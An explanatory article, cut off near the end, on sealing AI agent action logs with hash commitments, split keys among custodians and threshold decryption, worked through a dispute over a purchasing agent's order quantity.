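# Sealed agent records: public commitments, split keys and opening in disputes

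## What are sealed agent records, and what problem do they answer?

A sealed agent record is an account of something an AI agent did. The person or organisation that runs the agent (the operator) can no longer change the record, and outsiders cannot yet read it. The operator encrypts the record and publishes a short value, called a commitment, that fixes the record's content. Several custodians each hold a share of the key and open the record only under agreed conditions, typically a dispute over what the agent did. Some designs give part of the custodians' work to protected hardware. Most of the components are old. Commitments, encryption and split keys come from cryptography, and conditional release by a third party comes from escrow. Their use for AI agents' logs is recent, and much of it is still only proposed.

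Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent deals with a supplier's sales agent. Over a month, they log 1,000 actions: requests for quotes, stock checks, approvals and orders. The supplier then delivers and invoices 4,000 units of a part, but the buyer insists that its agent ordered 400. Three entries concern the size of the order: the order, the supplier's confirmation and an amendment that followed an hour later. Both firms sealed their entries as the agents acted. Five custodians each hold part of the key, and any three can open a record together.

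### What an agent action record contains

An agent action record is a structured entry of what an agent proposed, what it was allowed to do, what it did and what it caused. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype logging system whose entries have eight fields.

| Field | Contents | In the disputed order |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool call the model proposed, with its arguments | The quantity the model asked for |
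| Policy evaluation | The rules that checked the proposal, their verdicts, the policy version | The buyer's spending limit |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and the prompt the approver saw | The purchasing manager's name and the quantity on her screen |
| Execution | The exact command or call that ran | The quantity that went to the supplier |
| Effects | Return value, change of state or error | The supplier's reply |
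| Context provenance | The sources and earlier outputs the agent used; test or production environment | A stock forecast and the rival quotes it had read |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program and its tools | The software version that day |
| Delegation provenance | The requesting agent, the parent entry in that agent's log, the scope of its authority | The link from the supplier's confirmation back to the order |

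The format leaves out the model's reasoning, which Bindschaedler and colleagues consider too unstable across models and too closely tied to privacy and contract terms to log. By contrast, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft internet standard that lapsed in August 2026, included prompts, answers and, where available, the chain of thought.

Resolving the dispute depends on the details in the record. If the intent field has 400 and the execution field 4,000, the fault lies in the software between the model and the supplier. If both have 4,000 and the manager's screen showed 400, it lies in the approval step. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the point more generally. Compliance with a machine-checkable rule such as "no order above 1,000 units without a manager's approval" is undecidable if none of the relevant entries has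 an approval field, however many events the operator logs. Sparse logs quickly run into this problem. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), each entry holds the agent, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's arguments. Such an entry would prove that the buyer's agent placed an order at 14:02, but the quantity would remain unknown until somebody produced the arguments.

The same detail means that the log holds other people's secrets. The buyer's entries contain its spending limit, its employees' names and the prices that rival suppliers quoted in confidence. Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, points out that a tamper-evident ledger is deliberately hard to delete from, so an operator ends up keeping its most heavily regulated data where it is hardest to remove. He proposes keeping the data out of the ledger. In his reference set, 8 of 19 fields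 never leave the agent's environment in raw form, and the ledger receives a hash of the full parameters. This protects the secrets but weakens the evidence somewhat. A hash can confirm parameters that somebody produces, but nobody can recover lost parameters from it, and in the order dispute only the buyer would be able to produce them.

### The legal duty to keep logs

The EU AI Act will require some operators to keep logs. Article 12 requires that high-risk AI systems allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, and Articles 19 and 26 require the logs to be kept for at least six months. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose author is building a product for signing such logs, lists credit scoring, filtering job applications and insurance pricing among the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, but ordering parts is not on that list.

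When the article appeared, 2 August 2026 was still the binding date for the Annex III uses, and the EU institutions were negotiating a delay, possibly to December 2027. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Article 12 does not require a particular log format or protection against tampering, but Help Net Security argues that a log has no value as evidence if its keeper can alter it undetected. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping logs for twelve months because other frameworks set longer retention periods than the Act. They also note that authorities can demand the logs by making a reasoned request. An operator that had sealed its records and kept no readable copy would need its custodians' help to answer such a request.

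### Hashes, commitments and encryption

A hash function turns any input into a short fingerprint of fixed length, 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. For their fingerprints to match, both sides must write the record as identical bytes, so The Flight Recorder uses an encoding with a fixed order of fields and a fixed form for numbers.

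A hash alone does not hide a predictable record. Suppose the buyer publishes the hash of a short order entry, and a competitor knows the format, the part number and the price. The competitor must guess only a quantity between 1 and 100,000 and a time, to the second, within an eight-hour day. That makes 2.88 billion candidates. At ten million hashes a second, the competitor can try them all in under five minutes and identify the order by its matching hash. If the time is published unencrypted beside the hash, the search takes a hundredth of a second. Oswal's ledger has this weakness because it stores a plain SHA-256 hash of an action's parameters, together with their size in bytes. Oswal considers it an advantage that an auditor with a candidate set of parameters can confirm it exactly, but anyone else who can read the ledger can test guesses the same way.

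The cure is a salt, a long random string that the operator draws afresh for each record and keeps secret. The commitment is then

C = H(record, salt).

The commitment C is *binding*, meaning that the operator cannot later present a different record and salt that give the same C. That would require finding two inputs with the same fingerprint, which for SHA-256 takes on the order of 2^128 attempts. C is also *hiding*, meaning that nobody without the salt has a practical way to test a guess at the quantity in the record, because a 32-byte salt has 2^256 possible values for each guess. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a network for auditing AI reasoning, uses the same construction for votes. Each auditor publishes Hash(vote, salt) before anyone reveals a vote. Without the salt, anyone could uncover a vote by computing two hashes, since it can only be "pass" or "fail".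 The operator must keep the salt with the record, because nobody can check the commitment without it.

An operator can use a Merkle tree to publish one value instead of 1,000 separate commitments. The tree hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains, the Merkle root. Changing any record changes the root. To show that a record belongs to the set, the operator supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. For 1,000 records, the proof is ten hashes, or 320 bytes. The verifier uses them to recompute the path from the record to the root and compares the result with the published root.

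The Flight Recorder groups every 100 events into an epoch t with its own Merkle root M_t. It links each epoch to the previous one by computing R_t = H(M_t ∥ R_{t−1}), where ∥ joins two strings. It then writes R_t to a public blockchain with a pointer to its predecessor, which Bindschaedler and colleagues call anchoring. A missing epoch breaks the chain of pointers. In their tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and the anchor was essential against an operator that shows two versions of its history to different audiences. The guarantee covers only recorded events, not actions that bypass the recorder.

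Anchoring 100,000 events costs $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, against $6,885 on Ethereum itself. On the cheaper network, the buyer and the supplier would pay about two cents for their 1,000 actions. The computation was measured on a test network, but the fees and the price of the currency are assumed. Recording takes 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The paper's summary presents these figures as additions to plain logging, but its detailed results show that they are totals. Plain logging already takes 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection and the richer format together add roughly 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The workloads were mostly synthetic, but five real traces from a coding agent, 38 events in all, showed the same pattern.

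A commitment fixes a record's contents, and an encrypted copy allows the record to be read later. Symmetric encryption is fast and uses one key to lock and unlock data. Public-key encryption uses two keys, so that anyone can lock data with the public key but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. A sealed record uses both kinds: a symmetric data key encrypts the record and its salt, a public key encrypts the data key, and the custodians each hold a share of the matching private key.

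### Three simpler arrangements

Keeping one log that both firms can read would be less work, but it would expose information unrelated to the dispute. Neither firm could withhold anything, and they would find the disputed quantity in minutes. However, the supplier would also see the buyer's spending limit and rival suppliers' prices, and 997 entries unrelated to the dispute would stay readable for as long as the log existed.

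If each firm keeps a private log instead, its secrets are safe, but the log is poor evidence because the buyer can change 4,000 to 400 before showing anybody the entry. Published commitments stop the buyer from editing the entry but not from withholding it. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that anchoring does not make the record, the proof or the key available to the other side, and that the parties need a separate arrangement for this. If the buyer reports that its storage has failed, the anchored root proves that an entry existed, but the supplier still cannot read it.

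The buyer could also encrypt the log under its own key and deposit the ciphertext elsewhere. It could then no longer blame failed storage for a missing log, but it could still claim to have lost the key. Oswal objects to encrypted ledgers because the party under audit holds the key. The Flight Recorder allows an operator to release keys for single events, and describes the result as selective disclosure under a cooperative audit. A court can order an uncooperative buyer to hand over its key, or hold a refusal against it, and that may well be enough for two solvent firms in one jurisdiction. These powers help much less when the buyer is bankrupt or abroad, or has really destroyed the key.

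Sealing removes the operator's veto over opening records. With five custodians and a threshold of three, the supplier does not need the buyer's consent to a justified opening. Records can still be opened if two custodians are lost, and two custodians who try to read them together learn nothing. However, any three custodians who collude can read all 1,000 entries, perhaps without either firm noticing, a risk that the simpler encrypted log did not have. Sealing also does not hide a record from the operator, which wrote it and may have kept a copy.

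### What exists in 2026

Practice lags behind the designs. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and found few documented deployments in which people can reliably trace an agent's actions to a human, keep those actions within what that human delegated, and contest them afterwards.

Several of the 2026 systems commit to records and encrypt them, but leave the key with one party. The Flight Recorder derives all its keys from a single master secret on the operator's side. Kodathala's *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that approves or blocks an agent's tool calls, links its decisions in a hash chain and encrypts the sensitive contents under the gateway's own master key. Kodathala concedes that a privileged insider could rewrite the entire log undetected unless someone anchors its latest hash externally. In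 *Notarized Agents* (2026), the services that an agent calls write the records instead of the operator, as signed receipts that they publish in encrypted form. Only the agent owner's private key can decrypt these receipts, so losing it makes all past receipts unreadable, and the first version does not cover key escrow.

Two systems split the key, though neither does so for full action records. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearer one, a platform for checking that an operator ran the language model it claims to have run. The operator publishes the encrypted request and output with a signed receipt containing their hashes. A group of key holders has the private key in n shares, any t of which are enough to rebuild it. When somebody challenges a result, verifiers start enclaves, which are hardware-isolated areas of a processor. The key holders release their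 shares only to an enclave that proves it is running the approved program. The enclave rebuilds the key, decrypts the request, runs the model again and compares the outputs byte by byte.

This scheme splits custody of the key and opens the record in a dispute, but the dispute is about computation. In the order case, it could establish whether the model produced "4,000" from its prompt, but not whether a manager approved the number or what reached the supplier. It is also hard to see why Alves and colleagues list the operator as having no access to the plaintext, since the operator runs the model and does the encrypting. Their reported 10,000 runs with identical hashes test whether the model's output is repeatable and have no bearing on who holds the key.

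*TRUST*, by Huang and colleagues, describes threshold key distribution in a single sentence. In its design, auditors receive keys as part of their routine work, without any dispute.

*Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026), on auditing private transactions in blockchain finance, tested a threshold like the one in the order case, with any three of five regulators able to decrypt together. Distributing the key, a one-time step, took about 547 milliseconds. Joint decryption took under 200 milliseconds on average over 30 trials. The design also adds a blockchain entry for each opening that names the regulators who took part.

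## How is a record sealed, and how do custodians open it together?

An operator can seal a record alone, and the custodians act only when somebody asks them to open it. The procedure comes from blockchain trading, where researchers have built and timed it. Some traders there profit by reading other people's pending transactions and trading ahead of them. To prevent this, *F3B* (Zhang, Merino and colleagues, 2022) has senders encrypt their transactions, and a committee opens them only after the blockchain has fixed their order. Its prototype ran with up to 128 committee members. *VeilAudit* (Qiao, Dong and Gondal, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for the identities behind anonymous transactions. A committee that might include a court and a regulator can reveal an identity only after enough members have voted to do so in a public log.

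For an agent action record, the log entry takes the place of the transaction, and a dispute takes the place of the blockchain's confirmation. With the commitment added, the procedure has eight steps:

1. **Key setup.** The five custodians jointly generate a public key. Each gets one key share, and nobody holds the whole private key.
2. **Encrypting the record.** The operator draws a fresh data key and a fresh salt, and encrypts the record and the salt with the data key.
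3. **Encrypting the data key.** The operator encrypts the data key under the custodians' public key, with a label that names the record and its opening condition.
4. **Publication.** The operator publishes the commitment C = H(record, salt) and stores both ciphertexts where the other firm can fetch them.
5. **Request.** In a dispute, the supplier sends the custodians the encrypted data key, its label and evidence that the opening condition holds.
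6. **Decryption shares.** Each custodian checks the ciphertext and the evidence, then computes a decryption share from its key share.
7. **Combination.** The adjudicator, meaning the arbitrator or court that decides the dispute, combines any three decryption shares and recovers the data key.
8. **Check.** The adjudicator decrypts the record and the salt, recomputes H(record, salt) and compares the result with C.

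Because each record has its own data key, opening the disputed order reveals nothing about the other 999 entries. If the check in step 8 fails, the operator encrypted something other than what it committed to. The adjudicator then knows the operator cheated or made a mistake but still lacks the true record, so it would be better to detect the mismatch when the record is sealed.

Zhang and colleagues describe an optional check in which the sender also publishes a hash of the data key. One party can then recover the key and pass it on, and everyone else can confirm it by computing a single hash. This hash needs no salt, because nobody can guess a random key.

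### Splitting the key

In 1979, Adi Shamir published the standard way to split a key. It works because two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1. For a threshold of three, the private key is the value of a parabola at zero, and each custodian holds a different point on that parabola, other than the one at zero.

A toy example uses the private key 7 and the polynomial

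f(x) = 7 + 4x + 3x² (mod 11),

where "mod 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Custodian 1 receives f(1) = 14, which leaves 3. Custodians 2 to 5 receive 5, 2, 5 and 3. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key from their shares with a fixed formula, called Lagrange interpolation:

f(0) = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + 1·f(3) = 9 − 15 + 2 = −4 = 7 (mod 11).

The coefficients 3, −3 and 1 depend only on which custodians take part. The coefficient of custodian i is the product of j/(j − i) over the other participants j, so for custodian 1 it is (2/1)·(3/2) = 3.

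Two custodians who pool their shares learn nothing about the key. Suppose custodians 1 and 2 hold the shares 3 and 5. For each of the 11 possible keys, exactly one polynomial of the required form passes through their two points, so every key remains equally likely.

### Decrypting without rebuilding the key

Threshold ElGamal encryption lets the custodians decrypt one record's ciphertext while the private key stays split among them. If they pooled their key shares instead, whoever combined them would have the private key and could read every record sealed under it. Das, Ren and Yang describe the scheme in a recent paper, *Adaptively Secure Threshold ElGamal Decryption from DDH*, and trace it to Yvo Desmedt.

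The toy version uses powers of g = 2 modulo 23. Since 2^11 = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1, the powers repeat every eleven steps, so exponents follow arithmetic modulo 11, as the key shares do. The public key is 2^7 = 128, which is 13 modulo 23.

Let the data key be 9. To encrypt it, the operator draws a random number r = 3 and computes two values:

u = g^r = 2^3 = 8

c = 13^r · 9 = 12 · 9 = 108 = 16 (mod 23).

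The ciphertext is (8, 16). The number 12 masks the data key. The operator knows r, so it can compute the mask as 13^3. Anyone who knew the private key, 7, could compute the same mask as 8^7, since both equal 2^(3·7). The custodians need 8^7 without anyone knowing the 7, so each raises 8 to the power of its own key share.

| Custodian | Key share | Verification key (2 to the key share) | Decryption share (8 to the key share) |
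|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 6 |

The adjudicator combines the first three decryption shares, with the Lagrange coefficients as exponents:

6^3 · 16^(−3) · 18^1 = 12 (mod 23).

Dividing 16 by 12 modulo 23 gives 9, the data key. Custodians 3, 4 and 5 would compute the same mask using the exponents 10, −15 and 6.

Anybody can break the toy key by trying eleven exponents until one gives 13. Zhang and colleagues use an elliptic curve on which the number of possible exponents has 76 digits and the best known attacks take about 2^128 steps. The public key still determines the private key in principle, so secrecy depends on the private key being too hard to compute.

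### Generating the key without a dealer

In the toy example, a dealer chose the polynomial and therefore knew the private key. The dealer could read every record alone, which would defeat the purpose of having five custodians. Distributed key generation removes the need for a dealer. *ETHTID* (Stengele, Raiber and colleagues, 2021) implements it on Ethereum for groups that want to publish sealed messages at an agreed time.

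Each custodian chooses a secret number and publishes g raised to that number. Suppose the five secrets are 1, 9, 3, 10 and 6. The custodians publish 2, 6, 8, 12 and 18, whose product modulo 23 is 13, and this is the group's public key. The private key is the sum of the secrets, which is 29, or 7 modulo 11, but nobody does this addition and no custodian has seen the result.

At this stage, all five custodians would have to cooperate to open the record, so each one splits its own secret with Shamir's method and privately sends one share to every other custodian. Each custodian then adds the four shares it received to the one it kept from its own polynomial. The total is a point on the sum of the five polynomials, and it is that custodian's final key share.

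A dishonest custodian could send inconsistent shares, so that some groups of three would later recover the wrong key. To prevent this, each custodian publishes g raised to every coefficient of its polynomial. A recipient can then check its share against these public values without learning the coefficients. In ETHTID, a member who receives a bad share submits proof to a blockchain program that confiscates the sender's deposit and excludes the sender. Stengele and colleagues found the procedure feasible for a council of more than 200 members.

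A member who acts last can also bias the public key somewhat. Stengele and colleagues argue that this is harmless when the key is used only for encryption, and they leave out the countermeasure to save fees. Zhang and colleagues use an older protocol by Rosario Gennaro and others.

ETHTID opens differently from a sealed record. At the scheduled time, the council members rebuild the whole private key and publish it, so everybody can read every message. That suits a sealed-bid auction, where all bids open together, but in the order dispute it would also expose all the unrelated entries.

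### Checking a decryption share

A custodian can also sabotage an opening. If custodian 3 sends 16 instead of 18, the combination gives a mask of 3 and a data key of 13. The record will not decrypt, and the adjudicator cannot tell which custodian was at fault. Each custodian therefore sends its decryption share with a proof that it used its real key share. The proof is checked against the custodian's verification key, which everyone has known since setup.

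For custodian 3, the claim is that one secret exponent turns 2 into 4, its verification key, and 8 into 18, its decryption share. David Chaum and Torben Pedersen devised a proof for such claims. The custodian draws a random number s = 4 and publishes 8^4 = 2 and 2^4 = 16. It then receives a random challenge, say e = 5, and answers with

z = s + e · (key share) = 4 + 5 · 2 = 14 = 3 (mod 11).

The adjudicator checks two equations modulo 23:

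8^z = 2 · 18^e, where both sides equal 6

2^z = 16 · 4^e, where both sides equal 8.

With the false share 16 in place of 18, the right side of the first equation becomes 12, and the check fails. A false share passes only if the challenge happens to take one particular value. The chance of that is 1 in 11 here, and on a real curve it is practically impossible. The answer z does not reveal the key share, because the random s masks it. But the custodian must draw a new s each time, because two answers with the same s and different challenges would let anyone solve for the key share.

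In practice, the custodian computes the challenge itself by hashing its decryption share and the two values it has just published, so it cannot choose a convenient one. The adjudicator discards any share that fails the check and asks another custodian for one.

### Binding each ciphertext to its label

Threshold ElGamal as described so far has a serious weakness. A competitor could copy the buyer's ciphertext (8, 16) from public storage, stage a dispute with a friendly firm, and present the ciphertext as one of its own records to have it opened. *CALYPSO* (Kokoris-Kogias, Alp and colleagues, 2021) describes this attack on a system for sharing confidential data, where an outsider copies somebody's encrypted key material into a new request and names herself as the authorised reader.

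Custodians who kept a list of known ciphertexts would recognise an exact copy, but the competitor can easily disguise it. The competitor multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by 2 · 13, which gives (16, 2) modulo 23. This is a valid encryption of 18, twice the data key, with r = 4 instead of 3. Neither number matches the original. The custodians open it in good faith, and the competitor halves the result to get the buyer's data key.

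The remedy is a label that nobody can detach from the ciphertext. Shoup and Gennaro (2001), in *Securing Threshold Cryptosystems against Chosen Ciphertext Attack*, illustrate it with wiretaps. Two parties encrypt their conversation key to a third party, with a label containing their identities and the time. The third party decrypts the key only if the label matches the people and period in a court order. For the disputed order, the label could contain the commitment C, the names of both firms, the opening condition and the adjudicator's public key. The label is public, so it should not contain anything the record is meant to hide.

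With a single decryptor, the operator could put a hash of the label inside the encrypted message. The decryptor would compare the two after decrypting and withhold the message if they differed. Shoup and Gennaro point out that this fails with several custodians. The custodians cannot see the hash until they have combined their shares, and by then a corrupt custodian has also seen the message. They therefore need a check they can run before anyone decrypts anything.

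In Shoup and Gennaro's scheme TDH2, which Zhang and colleagues use, the operator computes a second value u′ = g′^r, where g′ is another public base, and proves that u and u′ have the same exponent r. The proof has the same form as the one for decryption shares, but its challenge is a hash that covers the whole ciphertext and the label. If the competitor changes the label or any part of the ciphertext, the challenge changes and the old answer no longer fits. Computing a new answer would require r, which only the operator knows, so the custodians reject both the relabelled copy and the disguised one. They still have to read the label and refuse requests that do not meet its condition, because the proof does not check whether the condition is met.

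Cryptographers call this property security against chosen-ciphertext attack. Shoup and Gennaro define it as a game in which the attacker controls t − 1 custodians and knows their key shares. The attacker may send the honest custodians any ciphertexts and collect the decryption shares. They then choose two messages of equal length and a label, and receive an encryption of one of the messages, picked at random. After that, they may submit anything except that exact ciphertext. The label counts as part of the ciphertext, so they may submit the same encrypted message under another label. The scheme is secure if they still cannot guess which message was encrypted noticeably better than chance. An attacker can win immediately against plain threshold ElGamal by using the trick with (16, 2).

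A simpler design, which Shoup and Gennaro call TDH0, omits u′ and attaches only a proof that the sender knows r. The intuition is that somebody who knows r can already decrypt the message without the custodians, so gains nothing from their help. Several papers claimed that TDH0 was secure, but Shoup and Gennaro found that the usual method of proof fails, because an attacker can prepare a chain of ciphertexts in which each link doubles the work of the proof's simulation. They claim only that nobody could prove TDH0 secure with known techniques, not that it is insecure.

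The security proof for TDH2 treats the hash function as perfectly random. Shoup and Gennaro consider such a proof strong evidence of security, but weaker than a proof without that assumption. The proof also covers only an attacker who chooses which custodians to corrupt before the key exists. Someone who wants to read a particular order would more likely wait until it is sealed and then look for a custodian to bribe. Das and colleagues explain that the proof does not extend to this case because its simulation publishes a verification key for each custodian without knowing all the key shares. If the attacker later corrupts a custodian whose share the simulation does not know, it cannot produce a share that matches the published key.

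This is a gap in the proof, and Das and colleagues do not present an attack that exploits it. In their repaired scheme, each decryption share includes extra factors that cancel out when the shares are combined, and they describe its efficiency as comparable to the original's. Shoup (2025), in *Back to the future*, closes the same gap with a small modification of TDH2. One of his variants can replace TDH2 in a running system without changing the public key, so custodians could adopt it and still open records sealed earlier.

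### Keeping the record from the custodians

If the custodians publish their decryption shares, anyone with the ciphertext can combine them and read the record, including the custodians. Zhang and colleagues want this for transactions that are about to become public anyway. In the order dispute, only the adjudicator and perhaps the two firms should read the entry, so each custodian can encrypt its share to the adjudicator's public key. Shoup and Gennaro suggest putting the recipient's key in the label so a requester cannot redirect the plaintext to someone else.

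Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues let a helper check and combine the custodians' outputs without learning the mask. For example, suppose the adjudicator has the private key 2 and the public key A = 2^2 = 4. The custodians multiply u by A before they apply their key shares, so they work with 8 · 4 = 32, or 9 modulo 23. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 produce 16, 8 and 12, which the helper combines into 4. This is the mask multiplied by 13^2. Only the adjudicator knows the exponent 2, so only the adjudicator can divide 4 by 13^2 = 8 and get the mask, 12.

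The custodians must first verify that the adjudicator knows the private key for A. Otherwise, a dishonest requester could choose A so that u · A equals the first number of a different record's ciphertext, and the custodians would unknowingly open that record. Encrypting the shares does not prevent three custodians from pooling their results in private.

### What it costs

The arithmetic takes milliseconds. Malkhi and Szalachowski (2022), in *Maximal Extractable Value (MEV) Protection on a DAG*, timed TDH2 on an Apple M1 Pro laptop processor, with 16 custodians and a threshold of six. They compared TDH2 with a more direct method, in which the sender splits each data key with Shamir's scheme and sends each custodian a share.

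| Operation (microseconds) | TDH2 | Direct sharing of each data key |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt or split the data key | 312 | 53 |
| Compute a decryption share | 435 | none |
| Verify one share | 493 | 2.7 |
| Combine shares and check the result | 764 | 53 |

At these speeds, the buyer and the supplier would need about a third of a second in total to encrypt the data keys for their 1,000 entries. Verifying and combining three shares for each of the three disputed entries would take the adjudicator under 7 milliseconds.

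Direct sharing is more than fifty times faster than TDH2 at opening, 66 microseconds against 3.7 milliseconds for one custodian's full work. Malkhi and Szalachowski prefer it for blockchains that process many transactions a second. It suits sealed logs less well because the operator would have to reach the custodians for every entry, and the five of them would have to keep 5,000 shares for a month's log in case of a dispute. With TDH2, each custodian keeps one key share, however many records the operators seal.

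Zhang and colleagues report that the encrypted data key takes 80 bytes for any number of custodians, although the ciphertext in their appendix has five components besides the label, and these would total 160 bytes at 32 bytes each. They also tested a variant that stores an encrypted share for every custodian beside the transaction. It lets the sender choose new custodians each time, but takes 792 bytes with eight custodians and 12,432 with 128.

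Communication adds more time than the arithmetic. With 128 custodians and a simulated network delay of 100 milliseconds, Zhang and colleagues needed 197 milliseconds to recover a key and execute the transaction. This excludes the time custodians take to prepare their shares, because they can do that while waiting for the blockchain. The system recovered about five keys a second one at a time and 359 a second in batches of 2,048, so it could open the whole month's log in under six seconds. Key generation among the 128 custodians took 144 seconds. The 2026 test with five regulators is closer in size to the order case, and both of its steps took well under a second.

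Systems that also log each request on a blockchain are much slower. In the document-sharing application that Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues built, a read request took from 10 seconds with four custodians to 150 seconds with 256. For the underlying protocol with 16 to 128 custodians, they report 0.2 to 8 seconds in their abstract but 2 to 17 seconds in their introduction. Even a 150-second delay would hardly matter in a dispute that takes an arbitrator weeks.

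## How can others know that the ciphertext holds the committed record?

Suppose the buyer publishes a valid commitment to its order but deposits random noise as the ciphertext. Neither the supplier nor the custodians can tell the noise from a good ciphertext. Months later, three custodians open the entry, the adjudicator gets gibberish, and the buyer blames a software fault. The eight-step procedure catches the mismatch only in its last step. The Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues has the same weakness, because the auditor compares the decrypted entry with the committed hash only after the operator discloses the key.

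The two firms can deal with this by contract, by opening a sample of records early, or by requiring a proof with every record.

### A presumption against the operator

The contract can say that if a record does not open, the adjudicator will accept the other side's account of it. In the order case, the buyer would then owe for 4,000 units. This term requires no extra work until there is a dispute, and it gives the buyer a reason to test its software. Before applying it, the adjudicator must rule out other causes. The buyer is at fault if the custodians' proofs show that their decryption shares were correct and the published hashes of both ciphertexts show that the storage service returned what the buyer deposited.

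Under a presumption, a party can still encrypt noise instead of the record if it is willing to pay the resulting claim. If the true entry would reveal a kickback to the purchasing manager, the buyer may prefer to pay for 3,600 unwanted parts. The clause also doesn't help a regulator or an injured outsider who needs the record itself.

A presumption also doesn't establish what happened. In a constructed case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), an agent sends an email that needed prior approval, and the firm loses that hour's approval log in a storage migration. Zhao treats the lost log as a record-keeping failure and concludes that whether the email complied can't be determined. Reporting a violation would be an error, because the approval may have been given and its record lost.

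### Random test openings

If 1% of the entries in a large log are bad, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. Random checks work well against faulty software, which tends to spoil many records. Software escrow agents check deposits for similar reasons.

A buyer with one order to hide needs to spoil only one entry. In a log of 1,000 entries, testers who open 300 have a 30% chance of finding it, and they would have to open 950 for a 95% chance. Each test also shows a confidential record to the tester. The testers must choose the entries after sealing, in a way the buyer cannot predict, or the buyer will make sure that those entries are sound.

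Takahashi and Zaverucha, in *Verifiable Encryption from MPC-in-the-Head* (2024), object to test openings in a related setting, the backup of cryptographic keys. An administrator could test a backup by importing it into a second device, but this can be expensive and spreads the key to more places than necessary.

### Proving what a ciphertext contains

Verifiable encryption lets the operator prove that a ciphertext contains a value with a stated property, without revealing the value. If the proof passes, the custodians will recover a value with that property, even if the operator is dishonest. The custodians do not have to take part in the proof, because it needs only their public key. The supplier or the storage service could check each proof on the day of sealing and reject any record whose proof fails.

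The simplest proofs are about exponents. The operator picks a random number x, hashes it to get the data key, and publishes y = g^x. It then encrypts x for the custodians and proves that the ciphertext contains the same x that was used to compute y. In the toy group from the previous section, the powers of 2 modulo 23, x = 9 gives y = 2^9 mod 23 = 6.

Camenisch and Damgård (1998), in *Verifiable Encryption and Applications to Group Signatures and Signature Sharing*, use cut-and-choose, which amounts to a test opening on disposable values:

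1. The operator draws a random r = 5 and publishes g^r = 9.
2. It encrypts two numbers to the custodians: r = 5, and r + x = 14 = 3 (mod 11).
3. The verifier picks one of the two at random, say r + x.
4. The operator reveals the 3 and the random number it used to encrypt it. The verifier repeats the encryption and checks that 2^3 = 8 equals 9 · 6 (mod 23).
5. In a dispute, the custodians decrypt the other number, 5, and compute x = 3 − 5 = −2 = 9 (mod 11).

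The verifier learns nothing about x, because the random r masks it. An operator who replaces one of the numbers with noise goes undetected if the verifier picks the other, which happens half the time, so the two sides repeat the procedure. The custodians need only one good round, so a cheating operator must spoil every round and go undetected each time. The chance of that over 20 rounds is about one in a million. If the operator derives the choices itself by hashing, as the custodians do for their decryption shares, it can retry in private, so it needs about 128 rounds.

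Camenisch and Shoup (2002), in *Practical Verifiable Encryption and Decryption of Discrete Logarithms*, avoid the repetition by using a variant of Paillier's encryption scheme, which puts the message in an exponent. The key holder can recover the message because (1 + n)^m = 1 + mn (mod n²). With n = 15 and m = 7, 16^7 leaves 106 modulo 225, which is 1 + 7 · 15. The key holder removes a mask and reads the 7 directly from the 106. Since x is now an exponent in both the ciphertext and y, one proof that the exponents are equal links them. However, Takahashi and Zaverucha point out that the scheme works only in groups suited to Paillier encryption. It cannot encrypt an ordinary elliptic-curve key, and the custodians would have to give up threshold ElGamal. It is also slow because it calculates modulo the square of a number with 3,072 to 4,096 bits.

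Takahashi and Zaverucha's own method builds on multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. It is called "in the head" because the operator simulates all the parties itself. The operator splits x = 9 into 1 + 3 + 5 and assigns one number to each of three imaginary parties. Working modulo 23, it publishes 2^1 = 2, 2^3 = 8 and 2^5 = 9, whose product is y = 6. It also encrypts all three numbers to the custodians. The verifier chooses one party's number to stay sealed, sees the other two, and checks their encryption and the product. The custodians can later decrypt the sealed number and add up all three. With N parties, a cheating operator escapes detection in one round with probability 1/N, so 20 rounds with 85 parties reduce the chance to about 1 in 2^128.

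The imaginary parties can compute other functions too. For example, the operator can prove that it encrypted a key for AES, the usual symmetric cipher, and that this key turns a known block of plaintext into a known block of ciphertext. One block does not uniquely determine the key, because an operator free to choose both keys could find two that encrypt the block to the same ciphertext after about 2^64 attempts. Takahashi and Zaverucha therefore recommend using two blocks, which at most doubles the size and time of the proof. For the public-key part they use Kyber, a standard scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

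Kyber's basic encryption can produce a ciphertext that decrypts to the wrong message. This almost never happens to honest senders, but a dishonest one can search for random numbers that cause it. Takahashi and Zaverucha describe attacks on Camenisch and Damgård's method when it is used with this kind of encryption. In these attacks, the verifier accepts a ciphertext that decrypts to unrelated random data. The remedy is to make the sender derive its random numbers by hashing the message, and the full version of Kyber includes such a step.

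All these proofs show that the custodians will recover the right x or data key. The record's own ciphertext could still be noise. To exclude that, the operator can use a general proof system and show that it knows a record, a salt, a data key and random numbers for which:

- H(record, salt) = C;
- the data key encrypts the record and the salt to the published ciphertext;
- the custodians' public key encrypts the data key to the second ciphertext.

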